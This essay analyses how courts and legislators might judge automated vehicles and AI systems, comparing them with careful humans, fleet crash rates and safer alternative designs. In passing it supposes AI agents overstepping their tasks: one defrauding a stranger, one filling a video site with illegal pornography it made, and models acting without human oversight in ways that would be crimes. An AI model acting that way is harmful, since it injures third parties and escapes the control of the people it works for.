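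The principles are still in draft, and the government published them for consultation on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Ministers grouped them under five themes in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. The industry body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the British insurance brokers' association, BIBA (2026).

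However, someone hit by a self-driving car in Britain will not have to show that a careful human would have avoided hitting them. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay if an insured self-driving vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, and how a careful human would have driven could matter in that dispute.

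### How to predict what a human would have done

If a child runs out from behind a parked van, whether a careful driver would have avoided hitting the child may depend on fractions of a second. Engineers estimate what the driver would have done with a reference model, which is a simulated human driver. Simpler cases, such as whether a careful driver would have stopped at a red light, don't need a model.

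The engineers first reconstruct the scene from the car's sensor records, including the positions and speeds of everyone involved. They then put the simulated driver in the car's place and decide when the danger would have become apparent to her. The car continues at its original speed while she reacts, and then she brakes or sometimes steers. The engineers calculate whether she would have hit the child and, if so, how fast. They can then use data from past crashes to estimate how badly an impact at that speed would injure someone.

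For a driver who only brakes, the impact speed is

*v*ᵢ = √(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*))

where *v* is the car's original speed, *d* is its distance from the child when the danger becomes apparent, *t* is the driver's response time and *a* is the rate of braking. If the driver starts braking before reaching the child and the number under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time.

Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second (29 mph) when a child appears 20 metres ahead. The driver takes one second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. She hits the child at about 19 mph. If she had responded in half a second, she would have stopped with more than a metre to spare. She would also have stopped in time with a one-second response if she had been driving at 22 mph.

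Waymo's estimate for the Santa Monica collision started the simulated human at the real car's speed, and a model that does this tests only the car's reactions. Waymo calls its simulated driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on". Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) explains that this driver is always attentive and never tired.

The response time is the hardest number to choose, partly because it is often unclear when a danger begins. A child may be visible on the pavement for several seconds before she turns towards the road. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping uses fixed figures for a car that cuts in from the next lane. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Waymo's researchers instead start the clock when events begin to conflict with what a driver would expect. They fitted this model to real crashes and near-crashes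 from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars.

This ties the model to how people really respond in emergencies. However, fitting a model to recordings is easier than predicting new ones, so a court should ask how well the model predicts events that its makers did not use to fit it. It should also ask how much attentive drivers differ. If some would have stopped in time and others would not, a single predicted impact speed does not show that uncertainty.

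Waymo's researchers have also simulated NIEON in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In place of drivers who had to respond to someone else's mistake, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes, while Waymo's own system avoided 75%. The real drivers avoided none, because the researchers selected only fatal crashes. The result suggests that NIEON is a demanding standard, but we can't infer from it how often a real attentive driver would have avoided these crashes.

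A model also cannot determine how cautious a driver should be before anything goes wrong. Careful professional drivers approach a row of parked cars at different speeds. Changing Lanes, a newsletter on transport technology, warns that after a crash someone can always argue that the car should have been going slower, so a company might never be able to defend itself. It proposes setting strict rules in advance for obviously dangerous places, such as school zones and construction sites. Elsewhere, regulators would state that a bad outcome does not by itself imply fault. This would help developers, who have to turn "reasonable care" into instructions before their cars drive on a particular street.

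### Is a careful human good enough?

Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* objects that the human standard is too low, given that human driving led to more than 40,000 deaths in 2023. But many of those deaths involved drivers who were drunk, speeding or looking at their phones, and these drivers fell short of the standard of a careful and competent driver. Far fewer people would die if everyone met that standard all the time.

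The objection is stronger where a machine can do something that no human can. Suppose a robotaxi's sensors detect a child in the dark, well before a person could have seen her, but its software mistakes her for a bush and the car hits her. A careful human would have hit her too, so under this standard the company owes nothing, even if a small improvement to the software would have prevented the crash.

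Abbott would raise the standard once computers are safer than people and practical to use. He would then judge human drivers against computers as well. In his example, a person is driving at 40 mph on a dry road when a child runs out 150 feet ahead, and the car hits the child. An automated version of the same car would have stopped in about 100 feet. The driver would be liable even if no reasonable human could have stopped in time.

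Abbott points out that the law already treats bad drivers this way, though it may seem unfair to someone who did their best. A person with slow reflexes is liable for crashes that an ordinary driver could have avoided, even if they could not. Once computers drive better than everyone, we will all be in that person's position. People could still drive if they enjoyed it, but they would have to pay for the injuries that a computer would have prevented.

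Abbott would not apply this rule where a suitable computer did not exist, was unavailable or cost too much, or where there was another overriding reason to use a person, such as a regulation. For example, if a perfectly safe car cost $1 million, nobody would be liable for failing to buy one.

A court could reach a similar result with the ordinary reasonable person standard, by finding that a reasonable person would have let the computer drive. English law may be moving this way for professionals. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. In a draft summarised by HSF Kramer, it takes the view that a professional can be liable for failing to use AI if a reasonable member of the same profession would have used it.

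Abbott prefers to compare what the person and the computer would have done in the same emergency. Suppose a computer is generally ten times safer than a person but only half as safe on ice. A woman drives herself, hits black ice and skids into another car. A court that asks whether she should have let the computer drive may blame her, because computers are generally safer. But if the court asks what the computer would have done on the ice, it will probably find that the computer would have crashed too, so she is not liable.

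Abbott would eventually judge computers against other computers. If an Audi drove itself into a child, the court could consider how quickly a self-driving Volvo would have stopped. This would deal with the robotaxi that mistook a child for a bush, but the dispute would start to resemble the product claims that the human standard was supposed to avoid. Jurors can't picture the Volvo's software the way they can picture a careful driver, and the best evidence of what it would have done might be a simulation run by Volvo.

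### Mistakes that no human would make

Machines may make some mistakes that are very unlike a human's. Rane argues that developers should study the type of mistake as well as the number, because people can more easily anticipate and work around a mistake they understand. For example, a pedestrian can guess that a driver looking at a phone may not stop, but she has no reason to suspect that a self-driving car will fail to recognise her because of the pattern on her coat.

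An AI system's strange mistakes are often the easiest to judge in a lawsuit, because a careful human would not have made them. Abbott imagines a self-driving system that has fewer crashes than people overall but more crashes with white cars. The driver of a white car could win by showing that a careful human would have avoided the crash. The crashes that the system prevented would not count in the company's favor.

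Koopman and Widen think a good safety record should not excuse a particular crash. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and that a drunk driver who runs a red light cannot rely on 40 years of safe driving. But a human's good record rarely depends on the same trait that caused the crash, whereas a developer may be unable to remove a rare, strange error without introducing others. In that case, liability makes the company pay for an error it could not sensibly have fixed. This is a reasonable way to compensate the victim, but it departs somewhat from the idea that only careless people should pay.

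Comparing one event at a time can also miss what happens when many cars fail together. Koopman and Widen mention faulty software updates and power cuts that disable traffic signals, either of which could affect hundreds of cars at once. If the stranded cars block every route to a hospital, the danger comes from their number. No single driver could have created that danger, so a court could ask what a careful person would have done in each car and still miss it.

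### Conduct that would be a crime if a human did it

American legislators have also defined some dangers of general-purpose AI by comparison with human conduct. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, requires them to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is a model acting without meaningful human oversight and doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The act counts only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

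New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, had a broader clause. It covered conduct a model engaged in without meaningful human intervention, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

Unlike the reasonable-driver standard, these clauses do not require anyone to work out how a careful person would have behaved in the model's place. Legislators used the human comparison so they could borrow terms from criminal law to describe terrible acts by something that cannot legally commit a crime. Neither act gives people injured by a model a new right to sue its developer.

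Rhode Island's S 358, a bill introduced in 2025, would have allowed developers to be held liable when a model injured someone through conduct that would have been a tort if a human had done it. The legislature ended its 2025 session without passing the bill.

### Can a developer answer for its model's torts?

The Rhode Island bill resembles vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for a wrong committed by another acting on its behalf. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, his employer has to pay, even if it trained and supervised him well. Some legal scholars would treat AI systems similarly, making the developer or user pay if the system's conduct would have been a tort had a human done the same thing.

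Courts would find this difficult without new legislation, because vicarious liability requires someone else to have committed a tort. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft concludes that vicarious liability does not apply to AI in English law, because an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable if an employee uses AI carelessly at work.

Ramakrishnan thinks it would be a mistake to make the model's behaviour the main test, even if courts could do so. He gives the example of a user who asks a model whether a mushroom is edible. The model says yes, and the user eats the mushroom and becomes seriously ill. If the model made up the answer, a court could compare it with a professional who carelessly invents information for a client. But suppose the model looked up the mushroom in a database its developer supplied, and the database was wrong. To decide whether the model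 was careless, a court would have to ask whether it should have trusted its developer.

If the developer carelessly supplied a bad database, it seems the user should have a claim whether or not the model was right to rely on it. Ramakrishnan concludes that a court should ask whether the developer took reasonable care in releasing a model that might behave dangerously. Training the model to act like a careful person may be part of that care, but it is not always the best precaution.

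In another of his examples, a user's conversation with one of a company's models suggests that she is suicidal. A week later she talks to a different model on the same website, which has no record of the earlier conversation and gives her information she could use to harm herself. The second model's response was not careless given the information it had. But the company could perhaps have passed on the warning, and the user's claim should not depend on which of its models she spoke to.

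Ramakrishnan also doubts that it always makes sense to call a model careless. A person is careless when she ignores a risk or gives it too little weight, but some models produce an answer, such as a diagnosis, without any reasoning that could be called careless. Abbott would reply that a victim cares about what the computer did, regardless of how it arrived at its output. This reply works better for a car that runs a red light, which is plainly careless, than for a diagnosis, which careful doctors sometimes get wrong. To judge a doctor, a court can ask whether she examined the patient and ordered the right tests. If a model only analysed a scan, the court can ask little more than whether a careful doctor would have seen the tumour.

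Even that comparison may fail if all careful doctors come to rely on the model, because a careful doctor would then have made the same mistake. Ramakrishnan raises this problem for comparisons with professionals' error rates, but it affects individual cases too. For some systems, there may be no suitable human to compare with. He imagines an AI assistant that runs a whole house and malfunctions, burning the house down. A caretaker does a somewhat similar job, but no caretaker controls every appliance at once.

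These examples are a strong argument against replacing the developer's duty of care with vicarious liability. They are a weaker argument against having both, since the mushroom-eater could then sue over the database however the court judged the model. Ramakrishnan replies that having both would distort developers' choices. For example, a developer might prevent cyberattacks either by training its model to refuse suspicious requests or by checking users' identities before giving them access. If the developer is liable whenever the model is too trusting, it has a reason to choose the training, even if the identity checks would work better.

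But focusing on the developer makes it harder for the injured person to prove her case. She must show what the company did wrong in training, testing or monitoring the model, and most of the evidence is inside the company. The human comparison appealed to Widen and Koopman because it let her show instead that the car ran the red light.

Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability has one important advantage. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to keep his online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger. A human who did the same would be liable for deceit. But negligence law generally gives strangers no claim for purely financial losses, so the victim might lose even if she could prove that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the developer's duty of care to cover models that behave much as a human wrongdoer would. Courts would then compare the model's conduct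 with a human's to decide what the developer had to guard against, but the victim would still have to prove that the developer had not taken reasonable care to do so.

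## Comparing accident and error rates

A single crash is weak evidence of how careful a driver is, because careful drivers sometimes crash and reckless ones can go years without crashing. Courts have little other evidence about human drivers, since most crash too rarely to have a meaningful accident rate. But a robotaxi company runs the same software in thousands of cars, so anyone with the figures can calculate its crash rate per million miles. Some legal scholars would therefore judge the system by its rate. If it injures people less often than the alternative, they would call it careful enough, and its developer would usually owe nothing when it does injure someone.

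The main argument for this is that software makes trade-offs across many cases. Suppose engineers make a car brake sooner for shapes that might be pedestrians. The change prevents ten pedestrian injuries a year but causes three when cars brake for plastic bags and the drivers behind run into them. Each of the three injured people can show that a human would have recognised the bag and driven on. If courts take the crashes one at a time, the company loses all three cases over a change that nearly everyone would have wanted it to make. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these technologies by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by an isolated incident or a viral video.

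Abbott uses averages too, but only to decide which manufacturers qualify for the negligence standard. He would still judge each accident separately. The law professors Mark Geistfeld and Mihailis Diamantis would let the average decide most cases.

### A fleet with one driver

Geistfeld argued in 2017 that a fleet in effect has a single driver, because one operating system drives every car in it. He proposed that when a fully functioning car crashes, a court should look at how the whole fleet performs, regardless of what happened in that crash. The manufacturer would meet its duty to program the car safely if testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles.

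The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers that the car might still crash. Geistfeld suggested that the warning be the annual insurance premium, which insurers would calculate from the same fleet data. He wanted federal regulators to adopt both requirements so that manufacturers would face the same obligations in every state.

Even with a good fleet record, the manufacturer would be strictly liable if the hardware failed or a programming error made the operating system malfunction. A bystander could also sue for negligence if the manufacturer had designed the car to favour its buyers' safety over other people's. A malfunction is hard to distinguish from an ordinary crash when the software learns from data. If a car fails to recognise a pedestrian because of the pattern on her coat, there may be no faulty line of code, but few people would say the car was working properly.

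Testing a fleet before sale is also difficult, because serious crashes are rare. In 2016 the think tank RAND put the human death rate on American roads at 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when

*n* ≈ 3 / *r*

A fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. To show that it was twice as safe, it would need 550 million, and more if anyone died. According to Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), RAND concluded that the test fleets of the time might need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

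Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles in RAND's figures, so about 8 million injury-free miles would show that a vehicle's injury rate is at most half the human rate. Geistfeld's test is therefore practical for injuries but not for deaths. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, mostly after opening its taxi service to the public. It considers this too few for a statistical comparison of deaths.

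### Pooling people and machines

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes that an algorithm should count as negligent if it injures people at a higher rate than the humans and machines doing the same thing, taken together. He thinks comparing it with humans alone would demand too little of machines that can do better. There are often too few other machines to compare it with those alone.

If humans crash at rate *h*, machines crash at rate *m*, and machines drive a share *q* of all the miles, the pooled rate is

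*P* = (1 − *q*)*h* + *qm*

Suppose humans crash four times per million miles and drive 90 million miles, while machines crash twice per million miles and drive 10 million. Together they have 360 + 20 = 380 crashes in 100 million miles, a pooled rate of 3.8 per million. A system that crashes three times per million miles passes because it is below the pooled rate.

Some years later, machines drive 80 of the 100 million miles. There are now 80 + 160 = 240 crashes, and the pooled rate is 2.4. The system with a rate of 3 drives as it did before, but it now fails the standard, and its developer has to pay for the accidents it causes. Diamantis considers it an advantage that the standard becomes stricter as algorithms improve and spread. In this example, it became stricter because the safer drivers had a larger share of the miles, although no human or machine was driving better.

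Diamantis also argues that his rule would encourage firms to release "all and only algorithms that make us safer overall", but whether a new algorithm makes us safer depends on what it replaces. If the pooled rate is 3.8 crashes per million miles, a new system with a rate of 3.9 fails the test. Yet it prevents one crash every 10 million miles if its users would otherwise have driven themselves, at a rate of 4. A new system with a rate of 3 passes, even if it takes its customers from existing machines with a rate of 2 and so adds ten crashes over the same distance.

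| Newcomer's crashes per million miles | Result when the pooled rate is 3.8 | Effect per 10 million miles if it replaces humans | Effect per 10 million miles if it replaces other machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | Fails | 1 fewer crash | 19 more crashes |
| 3.0 | Passes | 10 fewer crashes | 10 more crashes |

More generally, if a share *s* of the newcomer's miles replaces human driving and the rest replaces other machines, it makes the roads safer when its rate is below

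*sh* + (1 − *s*)*m*

This equals the pooled rate only when *s* is the humans' current share of the miles, so Diamantis's claim is right if a newcomer takes miles from humans and machines in proportion to how much each already drives. A robotaxi company that mainly competes with another robotaxi company doesn't do this, and neither does a firm that sells driving software to people who have never used any.

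The rule makes few mistakes about systems that replace human drivers while humans do most of the driving, but it makes many more later. Once the pooled rate has fallen to 2.4, a system with a rate between 2.4 and 4 fails even if it would replace only human drivers and so prevent crashes. The rule also ignores trips that replace a train journey, which add crashes whether the robotaxi's crash rate is above or below the pooled rate.

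A small developer may not know whether its system passes. If the system has crashed three times in a million miles, the 95% confidence interval for its crash rate (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes per million miles. The company would need to drive many more miles to find out whether the rate was below 3.8, and it would risk liability while doing so.

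### What the robotaxi figures compare

Waymo's robotaxis have done much better than the machines in this example. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. Waymo's cars drove those miles between 2021 and 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

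Much of their work went into counting crashes consistently. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore used the companies' descriptions to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They counted doubtful cases as crashes, which made the comparison less favorable to Waymo. They also excluded freeways from the comparison, since Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them, but they could not match the driving by time of day.

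Waymo's own comparison, on its safety website, covers more than five times as many miles. It uses human crashes on similar roads in the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. It also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
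|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all crashes a person would report | 50 million | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | 50 million | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, crashes with cyclists | 50 million | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 271 million | 82% lower | about 79% to 85% lower |
| Waymo, crashes with serious injury or death | 271 million | 95% lower | about 85% to 99% lower |

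The intervals for Waymo's figures are rough calculations from its crash counts, and they treat the human rate as exact. The true uncertainty is larger, because the human rate depends heavily on the comparison researchers choose. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's weighting is sensible, since dense streets tend to have more crashes. But a new system with 3 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco would have more than twice the human rate by Teoh and colleagues' figure and less than half of it by Waymo's.

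Robotaxis also injure fewer people partly because they are often empty. Nobody was inside in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used federal reports from several operators to compare how often crashes led to an injury. The share of crashes with an injury was 28% for driverless vehicles, 44% for driverless vehicles with someone inside, and 66% for human-driven vehicles. Empty vehicles therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles. Having nobody in the vehicle to injure is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of careful driving. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates are also 82% less common, and that these don't depend on whether anyone is in its car. This is a good reason to think most of its advantage comes from better driving.

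Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the human average does not make a system "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Diamantis's pooled rate includes them too, so a system could meet his standard while driving worse than a careful human. Excluding these drivers would require knowing how many miles sober and attentive people drive, and nobody records this.

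Other reference classes (the groups of people or systems whose performance supplies the rate for comparison) are easier to measure. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than the newest ones, so a more demanding reference class made little difference in this case.

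No such comparison is possible for the other robotaxi companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without it. If courts adopted a standard based on rates, legislators would have to make the other companies disclose their mileage.

### Diagnosing patients

Medicine has no standard unit like miles driven for comparing error rates, so researchers usually give doctors and machines the same set of cases. Microsoft tested its diagnostic AI system, MAI-DxO, on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. King and Nori reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) that the system diagnosed up to 85% of them correctly, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

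The system would pass easily if a court used these cases. But many patients have much simpler complaints than those in medical journals, and the system's lead might be smaller for them. A court would need an error rate for the kind of patient who was injured.

A fair baseline for a hospital's AI system is surely a doctor with the hospital's usual resources. The physicians scored only 20%, but Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the study restricted the physicians' access to textbooks and colleagues, which doctors normally have. They also considered 21 physicians too few to support broad conclusions.

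### When a model sets its own standard

Those resources will increasingly include AI, which leads to what Ramakrishnan calls the baseline problem. Suppose unaided doctors miss 10 tumours in every 100, and a cheaper, faster model misses 12. If every doctor starts using the model, the profession's error rate rises to 12 in 100. A patient whose tumour the model missed can no longer show that the model performs worse than doctors. She could try to sue her own doctor, but he did what every other doctor would have done.

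Pooling doctors and machines doesn't solve this. If doctors use the model for 95% of diagnoses, the pooled rate is 11.9 missed tumours per 100. The model still fails, but by a margin that a court could hardly distinguish from chance. A court could instead compare the model with the few doctors who work without it, or with records from before it arrived. But doctors who avoid a tool that most others use may be unusual in other ways, and old records become less relevant as treatments and patients change.

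The same arithmetic undermines Diamantis's claim that his standard becomes stricter over time. If one company drives 80 of the 100 million miles in the earlier example, its own crashes make up most of the pool. If its rate then rises from 2 to 3.9 while human drivers stay at 4, the pooled rate rises to 3.92 and the company still passes. However large it grows, it only has to crash less often than the average of everyone else. A small competitor with a rate of 3 would fail while the large company's rate was 2, but pass once that rate rose to 3.9.

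For general-purpose AI agents, it is hard to find a reference class. Ramakrishnan imagines that the United States has banned a popular video site, and someone asks a coding agent to build a near-perfect replacement. The agent builds the site but fills it with illegal pornography that it made itself. People don't routinely build copies of entire video sites alone, so there is no obvious human error rate to compare with the agent's.

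Comparing the agent with other agents also requires deciding which agents belong in the class. A court could limit the class to agents with the same basic design, or to those that use a similar amount of computing power. It would also have to decide whether to include agents that do other kinds of work. Many agents run inside software that gives them tools and instructions, and a different company may have written that software. If a court compares whole systems, one company's work affects the standard for another company's model. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to settle these questions.

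It is also unclear what to count when calculating an AI agent's error rate. A mile of driving is roughly the same unit for every car on the same street, but one agent's "task" may be to rename a file and another's to run a company's accounts for a month. An agent that accepts only easy tasks would therefore have a low error rate per task.

These objections to the comparison are much weaker for driving, where people and machines do nearly the same thing on the same roads. They are also weaker when a general-purpose model does one narrow job that many people still do without it, such as reading a particular type of scan.

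### What a good average means for the victim

Suppose a robotaxi hits a woman in a crosswalk, in daylight, where any attentive driver would have stopped. She wins if the court compares the car with a careful human, but under Diamantis's rule she gets nothing if the system's overall accident rate is low enough. In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, he said this would be so even if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided that the system caused fewer accidents than the current baseline. Geistfeld, by contrast, would keep strict liability for malfunctions.

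Diamantis could reply that the woman had benefited too. Before the crash, she was safer crossing streets among robotaxis than among human drivers, and she would have been wise to accept that lower risk if offered it in advance. This is a serious argument for allowing robotaxis on the road, but a weaker one for leaving her with the hospital bill, since she would still have had the lower risk if the company paid.

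The reply also assumes that her own risk went down. A system could be much safer overall but more dangerous for cyclists, and fewer injuries to drivers would do little for an injured cyclist. The IIHS data could not rule this out for Waymo, because they included only three crashes with cyclists. Waymo's newer figures show 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had. But a single overall rate could have hidden a higher risk to cyclists, so a court that used rates would do better to look at the risk to people in the victim's position.

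Even then, we cannot tell from the average whether a human would have prevented a particular injury. Suppose an AI system misdiagnoses 20 of 100 cases and a physician misdiagnoses 50 of the same 100. The physician could have correctly diagnosed all 20 of the cases that the system got wrong, or none of them. A patient whom the system misdiagnosed may or may not, therefore, have received a correct diagnosis from the physician.

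The rule can also be too harsh on developers. If a system's rate is slightly above the baseline, Diamantis would make the company liable for the accidents the system causes, apparently including those that a careful human could not have avoided. A driver with a bad record can defend himself by showing that he did nothing wrong on the day of the accident, but the company would not have that defense.

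Some of this unfairness comes from using one figure to decide both whether a company was careless and whether a victim gets paid. Families for Safe Streets, an American campaign group, would separate the two decisions. According to Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group wants injured people to receive automatic compensation, up to a limit, without proving fault. Carmakers, software suppliers, fleet operators and ride-hailing platforms would pay into a compensation fund according to their market share. Companies could dispute claims above the limit. After the woman in the crosswalk had been paid, the companies would settle among themselves who should ultimately bear the cost, and they could use accident rates to do so.

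## Comparing with a safer design the developer could have used

A robotaxi fleet can have an excellent accident rate and still contain a fault that its maker could have fixed cheaply. If the robotaxi that mistook a child in the dark for a bush belonged to such a fleet, the company would not have to pay under either the human standard or Diamantis's rule. Product liability law, however, would let the child's parents focus their claim on whether better software would have recognised her. The baseline is then the same product with a better design.

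In this comparison, the robotaxi still drives down the same street at the same time, with every risk that nobody could reasonably have removed, but without the fault. Its maker pays only for the injuries it could have prevented with a safer design.

### How courts weigh one design against another

Many American courts already judge product designs this way. The best-known version of the rule is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of the case law. Under this section, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". Lawyers call this the risk-utility test because the court weighs the danger the alternative would remove against the added expense and lost usefulness.

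Suppose the alternative lowers the chance of an injury from *p* to *p′*, the injury costs *L*, and each unit becomes *c* more expensive and loses *u* of its value to users. As a rough guide, the maker should have adopted the alternative if

(*p* − *p′*)*L* > *c* + *u*

For example, suppose one in every 1,000 buyers of a cheap table saw suffers a $100,000 hand injury, which is an average of $100 per saw. A brake that stops the blade when it touches skin would prevent 90% of these injuries, saving $90 per saw. If the brake adds $60 to the price and makes the saw $10 less useful because it is heavier, the saw without it is defective. If the brake adds $150 to the price, the saw without it is not defective, even though the brake would prevent most of the injuries.

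In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), a man who had badly injured his hand on a Ryobi table saw compared it with a design that had such a brake. The maker objected that the brake would have made the saw much heavier and more expensive. A federal appeals court upheld the jury's $1.5 million award because weighing these drawbacks was the jury's job.

The claimant doesn't have to build the alternative design. An expert can testify that it was practical when the company sold the product. But the claimant must account for the design's disadvantages, including any new dangers. A design that would have prevented her injury but injured someone else just as badly is not a reasonable alternative.

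California puts more of the burden of proof on the company. Under the state's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the claimant has to show that the design was a substantial factor in her injury. The company then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury still considers whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had. California's rule matters for AI because many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are in the state's courts.

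The result can also depend on how broadly a court describes the product. The Restatement gives the example of a toy gun that fires hard pellets and injures children. A gun that fires soft pellets is an obvious alternative if the court describes the product as a toy gun, but there is no alternative if the court describes it as a realistic gun with hard pellets, because the danger is what people are buying. Similarly, if a chatbot pretends to be in love with its users, a court could accept one that doesn't pretend as a reasonable alternative, but perhaps not if it describes the product as an artificial girlfriend.

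The Restatement makes a narrow exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable", meaning very dangerous and of little use to anyone. A court can find such a design defective without proof of a safer alternative. Few general-purpose AI models would fall under this exception, since hundreds of millions of people find them useful.

### When a better design would only have softened the injury

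Better designs often make accidents less severe rather than preventing them. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. General Motors argued that its design had not caused the collision. A federal appeals court replied that collisions are foreseeable and that a carmaker can be liable for the injuries its design adds to those the crash would have caused anyway. Lawyers call the added harm "enhanced injury."

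Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a robotaxi, too close for any car to stop. The robotaxi's software brakes late, and the car hits him at 25 mph, leaving him with a broken leg and a brain injury, which together cost $900,000. With a reasonable alternative design, the car would have hit him at 10 mph and broken his leg, at a cost of $60,000. The maker owes the difference, $840,000.

This subtraction works because the leg and brain injuries are separate. If the slower impact would also have injured his brain, the experts may be unable to say how much less severe the damage would have been. Under section 16 of the same Restatement, the maker then pays the full $900,000 if the claimant has shown that the defect made his injuries worse. Some courts instead require him to prove how much worse. The Restatement's rule is harsh on a maker whose defect added only a little harm, but under the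 other rule a badly injured person receives nothing when the experts can't separate that harm from the rest.

The rule could matter a great deal if courts extended it to chatbots, because many of the people in the current lawsuits allegedly had delusions or suicidal thoughts that a chatbot reinforced. Nobody can divide a psychotic episode into separate injuries as neatly as they can separate a broken leg from a brain injury. A claimant who proved that a defective chatbot had aggravated his illness might therefore recover for the whole episode.

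### Two bills that would apply the test to AI

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want to write the test into federal law. Their AI LEAD Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate as *S. 2937* (2025) on 29 September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court. Hawley explained the idea in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* by pointing out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child.

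The bill borrows the Restatement's language almost word for word. A plaintiff who alleges a defective design must prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks when the developer sold or distributed the system. She does not have to prove this if the design is manifestly unreasonable. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define "manifestly unreasonable", so a judge could read it more broadly than the Restatement does. The bill would also let a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause.

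Another clause makes developers strictly liable for a dangerous defect even if they took "all possible care". This may change less than it seems to, because a court still has to decide whether the system was defective. If proving a defect requires showing that a safer alternative design existed, the claimant has to prove much the same facts as in a negligence case. But the bill attaches the alternative-design requirement to its clause on careless design and doesn't clearly extend it to the strict liability clause, so courts would have to decide whether it applies to both.

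The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which generally sides with defendants, objected that the bill's findings blame chatbots for the deaths of teenagers although no court had yet held a chatbot company liable. BillTrack50 gives the bill's last action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and in August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

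State Senator Rachel Ventura introduced a similar bill, SB3502, in Illinois on 5 February 2026, and there is no sign that it has become law. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would require the claimant to prove that a practical alternative would have reduced the risk "without significantly impairing the usefulness of the product" to its intended and legitimate users. Read literally, it would also require the claimant to prove that the developer had accounted for foreseeable misuse, which is presumably the opposite of what the drafters meant.

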